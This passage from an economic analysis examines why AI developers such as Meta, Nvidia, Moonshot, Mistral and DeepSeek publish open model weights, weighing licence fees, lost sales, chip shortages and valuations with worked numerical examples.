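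Patrick Wendell, a co-founder of the data company Databricks, which offers Llama to its customers, described the plan in terms close to Spolsky's. He thought Zuckerberg expected AI to be the next great wave after the internet and mobile phones, and was "basically commoditizing the market" to stop one or two companies from controlling access to it. Inside Meta, the research leaders Yann LeCun and Joelle Pineau argued in 2023 that an open Llama 2 would improve faster and at lower cost because outsiders would work on it too. Other executives asked how Meta could ever charge for a model once customers were used to getting it free.

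Abhishek Nagaraj, an associate professor at Berkeley's business school, told Goldman that the benefit to Meta was "the big puzzle" and "hard to justify" in purely economic terms. At the time, Meta expected its capital spending to reach as much as $40 billion in 2024, and some investors couldn't see when the revenue would arrive. Shweta Khajuria, an analyst at Wolfe Research, instead called the release "a stroke of genius". She said it would attract talented staff and had let Meta catch up with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic sooner, because thousands of developers were improving Llama.

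Meta wanted the computers for its own products anyway, so most of the $40 billion is not a cost of release, which resolves part of the puzzle. Zuckerberg's argument about dependence is also mainly a reason to build a model rather than to release one. Meta could have run its assistant, advertising tools and smart glasses on an unreleased Llama, and Apple, Google and OpenAI could not have taken it away.

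Publishing Llama gave Meta outside improvements and a better chance that AI would not end up in one or two companies' hands. Even modest gains could justify the release, because Meta had no existing business that would lose sales and so gave up very little. If it spent $5 billion a year running Llama, and outsiders found ways to cut that by 2 percent that its own engineers would have missed, Meta would gain $100 million a year. That is tiny beside its capital spending but more than enough to outweigh what it gave up. Nagaraj is probably right that publishing Llama could not repay the investment in it, but the release only had to gain Meta more than it gave up by publishing.

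Meta's Llama 2 licence restricted use by companies with more than 700 million monthly users, mainly to deter other technology giants. So even in 2023, Meta did not want the lowest possible price for everyone.

### What Meta's later choices imply

Meta kept Muse Spark closed when it launched the model in April 2026. If openness had been worth $100 million a year to Meta through cheaper or better AI, waiting six months would have cost it about $50 million. Meta must have expected the delay to be worth more than that, whether from selling access, learning how the model would do in the market or having more time for safety work. The decision doesn't show how much each of these was worth, but it suggests that Meta no longer saw a large, urgent gain from driving down the price of models. That gain would have shrunk because DeepSeek, Alibaba and others had already been publishing cheap models for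 more than a year.

*Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg published an essay in favour of American open models on 10 August. He argued, as he had in 2024, that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI. The same day, Meta released Muse Glimmer, a small model distilled from Muse Spark. Glimmer can't replace Muse Spark for customers who need its full ability, so Meta risked few sales. The release is therefore evidence only that Meta expected to gain more than this very low cost.

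Meta's promise that day to publish Muse Spark 1.2 is better evidence, because that was its most advanced model on the market. But Meta had a few months to release a better one before publishing it. Nolan suggests other motives too, such as reassuring investors and regaining momentum after Meta's recent models fell short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Those gains don't depend on prices, so the promise can't be used to measure the complement strategy alone.

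Meta released Muse Spark Open in October, after Muse Spark 1.3 and a few days after the closed Muse Wonder. Lambert thinks the open model is most likely version 1.2 with extra safety training, which lowered its score on Artificial Analysis's index by about one point. He places it near DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash and behind GLM-5.3, released in August, and Kimi K3, released in July. Buyers could already download a cheap model of this quality, so the release probably did little to lower prices in general.

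Customers who won't use Chinese models are the main exception. Lambert observes that Western open models win far more users than Chinese ones of the same size and ability, even though the Chinese models usually appear first. Muse Spark Open may be the first strong model these customers can run without paying OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and it could considerably reduce what they pay. Meta itself would still save little, since it runs its own models.

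The licence also fits poorly with a plan to make models as cheap as possible. A developer with only that aim would let every hosting firm sell the model freely, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. If Meta charges the larger companies that need a separate agreement, they will pass some of the cost on to their customers. The old limit of 700 million users affected only a few very large companies, while the new revenue threshold covers thousands of ordinary businesses. Meta now seems willing to accept a smaller fall in prices in return for income or control.

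Of Meta's models, Muse Wonder would have served the complement strategy best. According to Lambert, only Anthropic's Opus 5.5 beats it on traditional tests, and no open model comes close. Releasing its weights would have made near-leading AI much cheaper, and the formula above gives the largest saving in that case. Meta kept it closed, so it must have valued exclusive access more than that saving and all the other benefits of a release.

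These choices suggest that price effects alone are worth tens of millions of dollars a year to Meta, perhaps a few hundred million, but not billions. This estimate is a judgment from indirect evidence, and it could be too low if Meta expects open models to prevent a future monopoly, because a small reduction in the chance of a very large loss can be worth a lot.

### Nvidia's interest in free models

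Nvidia has a more direct interest because it sells the chips that all of these models run on. Hardware companies have made similar investments before. Sun and HP, which sold computers, paid a company called Ximian to work on Gnome, free software for the windows and menus on a screen, according to Joel Spolsky's blog, Joel on Software. Sun and HP had tried to write their own and had, in Spolsky's view, "pretty crude software skills". Transmeta, which made processors, hired Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux.

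How much Nvidia gains depends on why an open model is cheap. Demirer and colleagues estimate a price elasticity just above one, which means that a 10 percent fall in price raises use by a little over 10 percent. If a release cuts prices by 10 percent because hosting firms accept lower profit margins than the closed seller did, each answer needs as much chip time as before, so demand for chips rises with use, by about 10 percent. If the price falls because the model needs 10 percent less chip time per answer, use again rises by about 10 percent, but demand for chips barely changes (1.10 × 0.90 = 0.99).

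The real response is probably weaker in both cases. The estimate comes from day-to-day differences in what hosting firms charge for the same model, and customers can switch between those firms more easily than they can find new uses for AI. If total use responds less than estimated, Nvidia gains less from thinner margins and loses sales when models become more efficient.

Spolsky also warns that Sun, by promoting Java, which let the same program run on any make of computer, made it easier for customers to buy a cheaper machine from someone else. An open model that ran equally well on every company's chips could likewise make it easier for Nvidia's customers to switch to cheaper chips. Nvidia therefore has a reason to publish its own models, designed to run best on its own hardware, as well as to welcome everyone else's.

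Nvidia's planned spending of $26 billion over five years comes to $5.2 billion a year. If Nvidia made 60 cents of profit on each extra dollar of chip sales, it would need about $8.7 billion in extra sales a year to cover that. The amount needed is actually lower, because Nvidia can also use the models itself.

Nvidia's own releases add little to its profit while other developers keep publishing, because it also sells chips to people who run Kimi, Qwen or Muse Spark Open. Suppose that open models as a whole bring it $3 billion a year in profit, and that its own models account for 5 percent of this. It then gains $150 million a year by continuing to release them. If every other developer stopped, Nvidia's models might preserve most of the $3 billion, and its price for stopping would rise up to twentyfold. Because it profits from other developers' models, Nvidia could also pay them to keep publishing.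 A buyer trying to get all developers to stop might then have to bid against one of the richest companies in the world.

### What investors' reactions show

If investors expected open models to help sellers of chips and cloud computing, signs of this might appear in financial markets. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, Björkegren (2026) looked for them mainly in bond yields, the interest rates governments and companies pay to borrow from investors. Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi had earlier found that long-term US yields fell around major AI releases, but nearly all the models they studied were closed. Björkegren added open ones, for a total of 47 releases between late 2022 and 2025, 23 open and 24 closed.

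He examined the 15 trading days before and after each release. For each day in that window he estimated how much yields usually moved, compared with their trend over the whole period, and added the daily movements together:

total change by day r = α₋₁₅ + α₋₁₄ + … + α_r,

where α_s is the average extra movement s days after a release, with negative numbers for the days before it. Many of the windows overlap, so he estimated the open and closed movements jointly, which keeps the effect of one release from counting toward another.

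Yields on 30-year US government bonds fell by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points around releases of closed models and rose by 0.11 to 0.15 around releases of open ones. The statistical evidence is stronger for the fall than for the rise. The difference persisted after dropping individual releases, looking only at 2023 and 2024, or changing the length of the window, though in some of these tests the rise after open releases was indistinguishable from the ordinary trend. A model's test score, its distance from the leaders and, among open models, whether the developer was Chinese did not explain the difference.

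One explanation he offers is that an open model lets many more companies invest in AI of their own, and their borrowing pushes interest rates up. The extra investment would benefit Nvidia. But investors may have changed their views about economic growth or catastrophic risk, or open and closed releases may have coincided by chance with different kinds of news. With only 47 releases and this many possible explanations, the result is suggestive at best. Even a firm result would describe the whole economy, not the developer's earnings.

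Share prices are more direct evidence, but Björkegren found no clear pattern in them. In 2023 and 2024, the shares of Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft, Google and Amazon all did worse around open releases than around closed ones. Over the full period, Google and Amazon did slightly better around open releases, and many of the estimates are too imprecise to distinguish from chance. The results don't support the idea that Nvidia's or Meta's shareholders expect large gains from open models, but they can't rule it out.

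DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. The largest single reaction came on 27 January, when Nvidia's market value fell by a record $589 billion, according to a news report that Björkegren cites. Commentators attributed the fall to R1, which raised doubts about how much companies would need to spend on AI. If good models could run on fewer chips, Nvidia would sell fewer, as in the case above where chip time per answer falls.

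None of that $589 billion went to DeepSeek. When a share price falls, shareholders lose money, but nobody receives a matching payment. If Nvidia sold fewer chips, the savings would go to the companies that would otherwise have bought them, and DeepSeek was a small buyer. Nvidia was DeepSeek's supplier, not its rival, so weakening it brought DeepSeek no customers. DeepSeek could have profited by betting against Nvidia's shares, but its gain would have depended on the size of the bet. For example, a $100 million bet against a share that falls 10 percent earns $10 million.

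The fall also does not isolate the effect of publishing the weights, because investors learned at the same time that a Chinese company had built a strong model and offered it at a low price. Much of the news would have been the same if DeepSeek had kept R1 closed and sold access just as cheaply. The Chinese government may have valued the damage to an American company for its own sake, but DeepSeek would have accepted far less than $589 billion to keep R1 closed.

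## Sales, licence fees and investment

Meta and Nvidia can recover the cost of a free model by selling advertising or chips. A lab that lives by selling access to its models has little else to sell, and an open release lets hosting firms offer its customers the same product. For such a lab, three sums matter most:

gain from release = profit on extra sales of its own + fees from hosting firms − profit on sales lost to hosting firms.

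A lab gains sales when people hear of it through its open models and then pay it directly. It earns fees only if the licence requires them. Lost sales count as lost profit, not lost revenue, because the lab saves the cost of serving the customers who leave. Adding new investment to the total usually counts the same money twice, because investors value a lab mainly on the sales and fees they expect.

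### Moonshot's sales, closed and open

Yang Zhilin founded Moonshot in 2023. According to Interconnected, a blog on technology and China, the company kept its first-generation Kimi model closed, then decided to publish the weights of later models because the response was so poor. Few people in the United States had heard of Moonshot until programmers found those later models cheap and good at coding. By December 2025, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, was selling access to Kimi K2 Thinking (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock adds 18 fully managed open weight models*, 2025).

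Moonshot's sales then grew very fast from a low base. In February 2026 TechNode (2026) reported that Kimi K2.5, launched in January, had brought in more revenue in 20 days than Moonshot earned in all of 2025, and that overseas revenue had overtaken domestic. In early March the company's run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) passed $100 million, according to CnTechPost's *Kimi maker Moonshot's annual recurring revenue tops $100 million after K2.5 launch* (2026). Twenty days at that rate would bring in about $5.5 million, so if both reports are right, Moonshot earned less than that in 2025, unless it counted a year's subscriptions as revenue on the day customers paid.

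Openness may not be the only reason the closed model failed and the open ones sold. K2.5 was also a far better model than the first Kimi, and it arrived when programmers were spending much more on AI.

Kimi K3 allows a sharper comparison, because Moonshot sold it only through its own services from 16 July and published the weights on 27 July. On 18 July the company's president, Zhang Yutong, wrote on social media that K3 had multiplied the run rate from business customers and produced the largest one-day increase in Moonshot's history, according to *月之暗面向港交所秘密交表，正式启动 IPO* (2026), a report by the Chinese business outlet LatePost. Publishing the weights can't have caused that surge, because it happened nine days later, but Moonshot's promise to publish them and the reputation it had earned with earlier open models may have helped.

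Moonshot repeated the pattern with Kimi K3.1 Pro, offering it through its API on 23 October and publishing the weights on 4 November, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. The model is in effect closed until the weights are published, so anyone with daily sales figures could compare the days before and after. Suppose that Moonshot sold $3 million a day before publication and $2.7 million a day afterwards, while sales of similar closed models usually fall to $2.4 million a day after the launch excitement passes. Publication would then have added $300,000 a day, or about $110 million a year in sales. At a 40 percent margin, that is about $44 million of profit.

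Moonshot hasn't published daily figures, and the monthly ones conflict. Mint's *Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro with better coding skills* (2026) cites Bloomberg for a run rate above $1 billion in August. finanzen.ch's *Moonshot AI vor dem Börsengang* (2026) gives about $1 billion for early October. If both are right, Moonshot's own sales hardly grew in the weeks after the weights came out. Hosting firms may have taken the growth, Moonshot may have run out of chips, or newer rivals may have caught up. But the October figure may just repeat the August one. Moonshot has applied to list in Hong Kong, and the prospectus should settle some of this.

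### What the Kimi K3 licence asks of hosting firms

The licence for Kimi K2 required a company with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name in its product, but not to pay Moonshot. AWS added Kimi K2.5 to its catalogue in February 2026, according to *Amazon Bedrock adds support for six fully-managed open weights models* (2026), and did not need a contract with Moonshot to do so.

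Moonshot changed its licence terms with K3, and Willison (2026) reproduces the new clause in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. A company must reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 for any commercial purpose if it or an affiliate sells access to models and the whole group took in more than $20 million over any 12 months. Interconnected calls the threshold "comically low", since almost every hosting firm exceeds it.

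The clause applies to fewer firms than Meta's terms for Muse Spark Open in one respect but is stricter in another. A supermarket chain with billions in sales can run K3 for its own staff without Moonshot's agreement, but would need Meta's agreement to deploy Muse Spark Open. A company like Amazon, which sells access to models, would apparently need Moonshot's agreement even to use K3 inside its own shopping site.

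In August 2026, Reuters reported in *Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over K3 revenue sharing* that Moonshot was seeking up to 30 percent of the revenue from K3 services on the three companies' clouds, citing three people familiar with the talks. The talks were at an early stage, and one source said the two sides still had to settle the split, access to data and how to audit the number of tokens (the units of text by which hosting firms bill). Moonshot had already signed similar agreements with some smaller clouds, and Chinasoft International, a Chinese IT company, had announced a revenue-sharing deal in July without giving the percentage.

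At least one of the large deals seems to have gone ahead. AWS made K3 generally available on 18 September, according to Báo Mới's *Amazon Bedrock của AWS chính thức tích hợp mô hình Kimi K3*. Three days later, 吕 (2026) reported in *Kimi与海外云厂商分成模式正式落地*, published by the Chinese financial outlet Yicai, that the revenue sharing had taken effect, with payments based on use, and that Alibaba's cloud had made a similar arrangement. wallstreet-online's *50 Milliarden* quotes Moonshot's head of international business as naming AWS, Microsoft and Nebius among its partners. None of these reports gives the agreed share. Moonshot asked for at most 30%, so an estimate that uses that figure as the fee is using an upper limit.

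Microsoft's customers had reached K3 sooner through the hosting firm Fireworks, which offered it on Microsoft's platform by 30 July, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 reaches enterprise users through Fireworks on Microsoft Foundry* (2026). When one firm sells through another, the contract has to define whose revenue the share applies to, because 30 percent of what the customer pays can be much more than 30 percent of what Fireworks keeps.

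The fee also affects prices. On the day Moonshot published the weights, seven hosting firms were selling K3 on the OpenRouter marketplace, and Willison found that most charged the same as Moonshot, $3 per million tokens of input and $15 per million of output. Open models usually become cheap because hosting firms undercut one another. If a million tokens of output cost a firm $7 to produce, competition can push its price down almost to $7. If the firm must hand over 30 percent of its revenue, it loses money at any price below $10, because it keeps only 70 percent. A revenue share therefore protects Moonshot's own sales as well as bringing in fees. One day of prices is weak evidence of this effect, and it is unclear whether all seven firms had signed agreements.

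A fee tied to revenue shrinks when prices fall. Moonshot priced K3.1 Pro at $2 and $10, a third below K3, under the same licence terms. If hosting firms match the cut, their customers must use 50% more for Moonshot's fee income to stay the same.

### Working out whether the fees exceed the lost profit

Suppose that hosting firms sell $400 million a year of a lab's open model and pay the lab 30 percent, or $120 million. The lab's gain from release depends on what it would have earned from those customers with the model closed. Suppose $100 million of the sales go to customers who would have stayed with the lab if it had been the only seller. Because the lab is short of chips, it could have served only $50 million of the other $300 million. With the model closed, it would therefore have sold $150 million and, at a 40 percent margin, made $60 million. Releasing the model gains the lab $120 million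 − $60 million = $60 million.

If the lab had the same model, licence and customers but enough chips to serve everyone, it would sell all $400 million itself by keeping the model closed, and make $160 million. Releasing the model would still bring in $120 million, leaving the lab $40 million worse off than if it had kept the model closed.

The size of the fee matters as much as the chips (figures in millions of dollars):

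| Share of hosting sales paid to the lab | Gain when short of chips | Gain with enough chips |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −60 | −160 |
| 10% | −20 | −120 |
| 20% | 20 | −80 |
| 30% | 60 | −40 |
| 40% | 100 | 0 |

The top row corresponds to the older Kimi licences. A lab in that position loses money on hosting and has to make it back through extra sales of its own or other gains.

In general, if hosting firms sell H and pay a share f, and the lab would have sold K at a margin m with the model closed, then

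gain = fH − mK,

and release pays when K is less than (f/m) × H. With a 30 percent fee and a 40 percent margin, K has to be below 75 percent of H, which here is $300 million. Each of the four inputs is hard to observe.

The lab learns H from the hosting firms' own reports, which is why auditing came up in Moonshot's talks. It collects nothing from firms under the threshold or from companies that run the model themselves. Analysts told Reuters that few customers would pay for the computers needed to run K3's 2.8 trillion weights, so the lab loses little revenue to companies running that model themselves. It would lose much more with a model that fits on one machine.

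The hardest cases for K are customers who use a hosting firm because they don't want to send sensitive data to a Chinese company. Moonshot would never have sold to them directly, so it loses no sales by collecting a fee on their spending. If such customers account for $130 million of sales in the example, the lab would sell only $270 million with the model closed, even with unlimited chips, and make $108 million. Releasing the model would then gain it $12 million instead of losing it $40 million.

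The profit margin can also determine whether a lab gains or loses by releasing its model. In early 2025 DeepSeek published figures for one day of running its models. Renting the chips cost about $87,000, and the day's output would have brought in about $562,000 if all of it had been sold at the full R1 price, a margin of nearly 85 percent. DeepSeek added that its real income was much lower because much of the use was free and more was discounted. If a lab did earn 85 percent, the lab in the example that is short of chips would make $127.5 million with its model closed and would lose $7.5 million by releasing it. A lab that charges low prices and pays for sales staff might earn closer to the example's 40 percent, but the margin varies by lab.

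The result also depends on what happens to the lab's chips when customers leave. The 40 percent margin assumes that the lab can stop renting chips it no longer needs. If it has already paid for them and they sit idle, it loses nearly all of the $150 million in sales, and release costs it up to $30 million. If it can immediately use them to serve customers from a waiting list, it loses almost nothing and gains nearly the full $120 million from release. A lab that has just stopped accepting subscribers is probably closer to the second case.

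Moonshot probably earns much less from licence fees than from direct sales. If hosting firms sell between $200 million and $1 billion of Kimi models a year and pay Moonshot 10 to 30 percent of that revenue, the fees come to between $20 million and $300 million a year. The first year's fees seem more likely to fall in the lower half of that range, because AWS only began selling K3 in September. Moonshot's net gain is the fees minus the profit it could have made by selling to the same customers itself. That profit is small for now because of the chip shortage.

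### How scarce computing power changes the gain

The behaviour of Moonshot and its customers suggests that the shortage is real. Moonshot's API capacity tightened quickly after the K2.5 launch, and CnTechPost reports that some business customers offered spending commitments of tens of millions of dollars, with prepaid guarantees, to get priority. Around the K3 launch, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers so that it could serve existing ones.

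Moonshot has also been willing to pay heavily for chips. It agreed to rent a cluster of Nvidia's B300 chips in Indonesia for $150 million and to pay about half up front, compared with the usual 15 percent or so, according to The Jakarta Post's *Chinese AI firm Moonshot reportedly scraps $150m chip deal in Indonesia* (2026). The agreed upfront payment was about $52 million more than usual. If tying up that money for a year costs a fast-growing start-up 20 percent, Moonshot was offering roughly $10 million extra to secure the chips.

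It then abandoned the deal. The US government bars sales of the B300 to China, and a new Commerce Department rule extended the restriction to Chinese companies that rent chips remotely. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above a certain size have 90 days to obtain a US licence. Moonshot had also discussed renting clusters of 8,000 or more advanced Nvidia chips in Europe, according to UA.News' *Moonshot AI szukała w Europie dostępu do chipów Nvidia Blackwell*, which cites CNBC. Two of CNBC's sources said the chips were for serving users, and one knew of interest in also using them for training.

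These restrictions make open release more attractive to Moonshot. American hosting firms can buy chips that Moonshot can't, so publishing the weights and taking a share of what those firms earn is its main way to make money from customers it can't serve itself. In the invented example, the lab would lose $40 million by releasing the weights if it had access to chips, but gain $60 million if it didn't. Export controls may slow the training of Chinese models and may eventually leave Moonshot with nothing worth publishing, but until then they increase what it would take to persuade Moonshot not to publish.

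The same arithmetic suggests that a buyer could keep the model in the example closed either by paying the lab $60 million or by arranging for it to rent enough chips at the ordinary price that it would prefer to stay closed. The chips might cost the buyer little, since the lab pays the rent. But only a government that controls the supply could offer the chips, and the United States is tightening its controls partly because a lab with more chips can also train a stronger model. An agreement would have to limit the chips to serving customers, which would be difficult to check.

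How much a chip deal is worth to a lab depends on whether the lab expects its customers to stay. If it expects a rival to publish an equally good model within months, it won't count on $400 million in sales from keeping its model closed, so the chips will reduce its gain from release by less than the example implies.

### Revenue at Z.ai, MiniMax and DeepSeek

Z.ai and MiniMax listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, so investors get published accounts from them, which Moonshot and DeepSeek have not yet had to provide. Both publish the weights of major models. LatePost collects their figures alongside a press estimate for DeepSeek:

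| Company | Revenue in 2026 | Run rate in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | 954 million yuan (about $142 million) in six months | $1.6 billion |
| MiniMax | $117 million in six months | over $800 million |
| DeepSeek | about 475 million yuan ($71 million) in seven months | none reported |

At a run rate of $1.6 billion, Z.ai would earn about $133 million a month, nearly as much as it earned in the first half of the year. Either its sales rose sharply over the summer or the two figures measure different things. LatePost notes that companies use ARR to mean either annual recurring revenue, which properly covers subscriptions that customers are likely to renew, or annual run rate, which can include one-off projects. Z.ai and MiniMax haven't said clearly which they mean. An estimator should use the accounts for what a lab has earned, and treat a run rate as a rough guess at next year's revenue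 based on one strong month.

Neither set of figures measures how much the labs lost to hosting firms. Marketplaces such as OpenRouter can help, because they record which firm handled each request. If a lab serves 40 percent of the requests for its own model and other firms serve the rest at similar prices, the other firms' sales are about one and a half times the lab's. If the lab had $200 million in API sales, the hosting firms would have about $300 million. Customers of these marketplaces switch suppliers more readily than most, so this method probably overstates the lab's lost sales.

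The accounts of Z.ai and MiniMax are evidence against the fear that nobody will pay a lab for models it gives away. Both companies grew quickly while publishing weights. They might have grown faster with closed models, but that may not have been possible for a lab three months behind the leaders and selling at a low price.

When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, it charged $2.19 per million output tokens, against $60 for OpenAI's comparable o1, and published the weights under a licence that lets other firms host the model without paying. R1 became famous worldwide, but The Information estimates, according to LatePost, that DeepSeek's revenue in the first seven months of 2026 was about ten times its revenue in all of 2025. That would put its 2025 revenue at about $7 million.

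A company that wanted to earn money from R1 could surely have earned more. If hosting firms took in ten times as much revenue from DeepSeek's models in 2025 as DeepSeek did, and DeepSeek could have captured all of it at an 85 percent margin by staying closed, it would have made another $60 million. That is a generous guess at what DeepSeek gave up that year, and it is small compared with the company's valuation, which had reached about $74 billion by September 2026, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026). DeepSeek began with money from High-Flyer, the hedge fund of its founder, Liang Wenfeng, so it could ignore sales for longer than a start-up that depends on outside investors. The reasons it has given for openness have more to do with attracting researchers than with sales.

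DeepSeek may become more interested in revenue. It is considering a share sale in early 2027, according to The Business Times' *China's next AI deals clouded by sell-off after Anthropic IPO* (2026), and new shareholders will ask how it intends to earn money. Moonshot introduced its fee while preparing for its own listing, and Reuters reports that Alibaba is also seeking a share of revenue from major users of its new open model. If DeepSeek follows, it would gain fees from release that it does not collect today, but it would also care more about sales lost to others.

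### Mistral's mixture of free and paid models

Mistral has moved in the opposite direction from Moonshot on licences. It released Mistral Large 2 in July 2024 free for research, but companies had to buy a licence for commercial use. In December 2025 it released Mistral Large 3 under Apache 2.0, which lets anyone sell access to the model. AWS added it and six smaller Mistral models to its catalogue that month, and under their licences AWS does not have to pay Mistral for any of them.

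Mistral has earned money from models whose weights it hasn't released and from services that a download doesn't replace. In 2025 it released the weights of Magistral Small, a model trained to reason step by step, and sold access to the stronger Magistral Medium. It also charges companies to install models on their own computers and adapt them to their needs. A bank that has tested Large 3 for free may later hire Mistral to do this work, and the contract counts as a gain from the release if the bank would otherwise have gone elsewhere. If a release wins 20 such contracts a year, each worth $2 million at a 30 percent margin, it adds $12 million to Mistral's annual profit. Mistral could estimate the number of contracts quite well because sales staff usually record how a customer first heard of the company, but outsiders would have to guess.

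This business also explains why Mistral may lose little by dropping its licence fee. Even if an American cloud company sells access to Large 3 cheaply, it will not give customers all of what they want if they need models kept in Europe, on their own machines and supported by the people who built them. Mistral also announced Large 4 before publishing its weights, which gave it, like Moonshot, some time without competing sellers of the same model.

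Mistral's investors seem to have invested for reasons other than openness. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines used to produce advanced chips, put €1.3 billion into Mistral in September 2025, in a €1.7 billion round that valued the company at €11.7 billion. An industrial customer that wants a European supplier could have made the same investment in a closed lab. French state support for Mistral has similar motives and makes it even harder to isolate the effect of openness on the company's finances.

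### Giving away a lesser model and selling the best

OpenAI and Alibaba release the weights of some models but keep their strongest closed. Interconnected notes that by offering its most advanced Qwen model only through its own cloud, Alibaba can earn money from its use and get customers accustomed to its other services.

An estimate of what a lab gains by releasing a weaker model's weights has to subtract the profit lost on sales of its best model. Suppose a lab sells $1 billion a year of its best model at a 60 percent margin. If customers move 2 percent of that work to the free model, running it on other firms' computers, the lab loses $12 million in profit. New customers brought in by the free model might add $20 million in profit, for a net gain of $8 million. If the free model were nearly as good as the best one, customers might move 20 percent of their work, and the lab would lose $120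 million in profit while gaining perhaps twice as many new customers.

Which models a lab can afford to give away depends largely on how far ahead its closed model is. After a lab launches a stronger closed model, it loses fewer sales by publishing the old one, which fits Meta's choice to publish Muse Spark Open a few days after launching Muse Wonder. So a lab may publish a model quite close to the frontier if it has something better ready to sell.

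A less capable open model can also reach customers on platforms where the lab's closed models aren't sold. OpenAI's gpt-oss models were its first on AWS. At the time, OpenAI's main partner was Microsoft, AWS's largest rival in cloud computing. AWS's December 2025 list includes gpt-oss-safeguard, a version that companies can use to check content against their own rules. OpenAI charges nothing for this version. Offering it may make OpenAI more familiar to AWS's customers, but any sales that follow will be hard to trace.

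A lab like OpenAI already withholds its best model without being paid to, so a buyer who asked it to publish no weights at all would have to replace only what it gains from releasing its lesser models, which is $8 million a year in this example. The same promise would cost more from a lab like Moonshot, which publishes its strongest model within two weeks of launching it and has no better one to sell.

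### Valuations and what drives them

Moonshot's valuation rose more than elevenfold in less than a year while it was publishing its best models (valuations from LatePost, except for October):

| Date | Latest model | Run rate | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | K2 Thinking | none reported | $4.3 billion |
| May and June 2026 | K2.6 | over $300 million | over $20 billion |
| July and August 2026 | K3 | over $1 billion | $35 billion |
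| Early October 2026 | K3 | about $1 billion | about $50 billion |

(finanzen.ch, citing Bloomberg, gives $31.5 billion for the summer round, perhaps because LatePost's figure includes the money raised.)

The difference between $4.3 billion and $50 billion does not measure the gain from openness, for several reasons. The first is that sales growth alone could account for the whole rise in valuation between May and October. The valuation grew about two and a half times in that period, while the sales run rate more than tripled between June and August. Openness may have caused some of that sales growth, but an estimator who has already counted the extra sales would count them twice by adding the rise in valuation that came from them.

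Investors were also paying for a better model. K3 came close to the leading American models and would have impressed investors even if its weights had not been released. LatePost attributes the higher valuation to new models and faster sales. Anthropic, which does not publish the weights of its leading models, reached a valuation of $1.8 trillion on its first day of trading, according to The Business Times.

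Moonshot's rise also can't be separated from the mood of the whole market. Z.ai's shares rose 2,000 percent in less than six months after its listing, then fell more than 85 percent from their June peak, which left them at no more than about three times their starting price. Z.ai kept publishing its models throughout, so openness can't explain both the rise and the fall. Shares in MiniMax, another open developer, fell below their issue price in November.

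Some investors gain from openness in ways that a company's valuation doesn't show. Alibaba and Tencent, which both run cloud services, jointly led a Moonshot funding round in early 2026, and Alibaba now sells Moonshot's K3 through its cloud. Alibaba may have paid more for its Moonshot shares because it expected to earn money from hosting the models. If so, part of the price is a return on openness that other investors would not have paid. That amount can't be estimated without the terms of the deal, which are private.

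A higher valuation brings a lab money only when it sells shares. Suppose a lab raises $2 billion at a valuation of $50 billion, $3 billion of which reflects enthusiasm about openness that proves unfounded. The new investors get 2/52 of the company, or just under 4 percent, so the existing owners gain that share of the $3 billion, which is about $115 million. If the $3 billion is justified, it consists of future profits that the estimator has already counted as sales and fees. The estimator should not add the $3 billion in either case.

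The exception is a lab that couldn't otherwise raise the money. Moonshot may have been in roughly this position. If its closed first model left it unable to pay for the next one, and the open K2 made it attractive to investors again, then openness saved the company, which could be worth billions to its owners. But that gain would come from releasing K2, not K3.1 Pro, because a company with a run rate of $1 billion can find investors whether or not it publishes its next model. So a buyer who wants Moonshot to withhold a future model doesn't have to compensate it for the rescue.

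For listed companies, share prices allow a somewhat better test. When a lab sells access to a model first and publishes the weights later, the price change on the second date excludes most of the reaction to the model's quality. If investors were already 80 percent sure that Z.ai would publish, the price change that day would reflect only a fifth of the effect. Z.ai was worth $66 billion in early September, so a 1 percent rise would be $660 million, implying a full effect of $3.3 billion. But Z.ai's shares are so volatile that even an average over a dozen releases would give only a rough estimate.

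## Developers' adoption and dependence

Licence fees and direct sales depend on people choosing a lab's model. An open release also attracts many users who pay nothing. Jamison and Yu conclude that developers release weights for later benefits, which makes sense only if some of these users eventually become valuable to the developer.

### How free users could become valuable

Some users improve the model in ways its developer can reuse. By August 2026, people had published 28,531 versions of Qwen models in GGUF, a file format for running models on ordinary computers. Only 54 came from Alibaba's Qwen team, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of a Hugging Face report. Alibaba gains only what it would otherwise have paid for this work. If it would have made 1,000 of the conversions itself at $100 each, it saved $100,000. Outsiders' work on the software that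 runs the models is probably worth more. If they do the work of 50 engineers who would each cost $200,000 a year, Alibaba saves $10 million a year, though rivals can use much of it too.

Some users become paying customers. A programmer who tries a free model on a laptop may later need more computing power and rent it from the cloud service of the company that released the model, perhaps along with storage and databases.

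Users may also stay because switching is expensive. A company that has adapted one model must test a new one, rewrite its instructions and repeat any extra training. Suppose this costs $30,000, and the company spends $200,000 a year on the model. Its supplier could then charge up to 15 percent more than a rival for a year before switching would save the company money.

This switching cost benefits the developer of an open model much less, because the customer can change suppliers without changing models. If Alibaba charges 15 percent too much for Qwen, the customer can buy the same model from another hosting firm. The developer can profit from the customer's dependence only if its licence makes hosting firms pay, or if it sells a later model solely through its own service. Cursor, an American company that sells a programming tool, built its Composer model from a large Chinese open model,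 according to Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models*. A product like Composer can depend heavily on a model without bringing that model's developer any money.

### What the adoption figures count

Lambert and Brand (2026) explain in *The ATOM Report* that Hugging Face counts a download each time software requests a model's files from its servers. Automated tests that fetch the same model repeatedly add to the total. A bank that downloads a model once and uses it to serve a million customers adds one download. The count leaves out downloads from other sites, such as Alibaba's ModelScope, and use of the copies that cloud companies keep.

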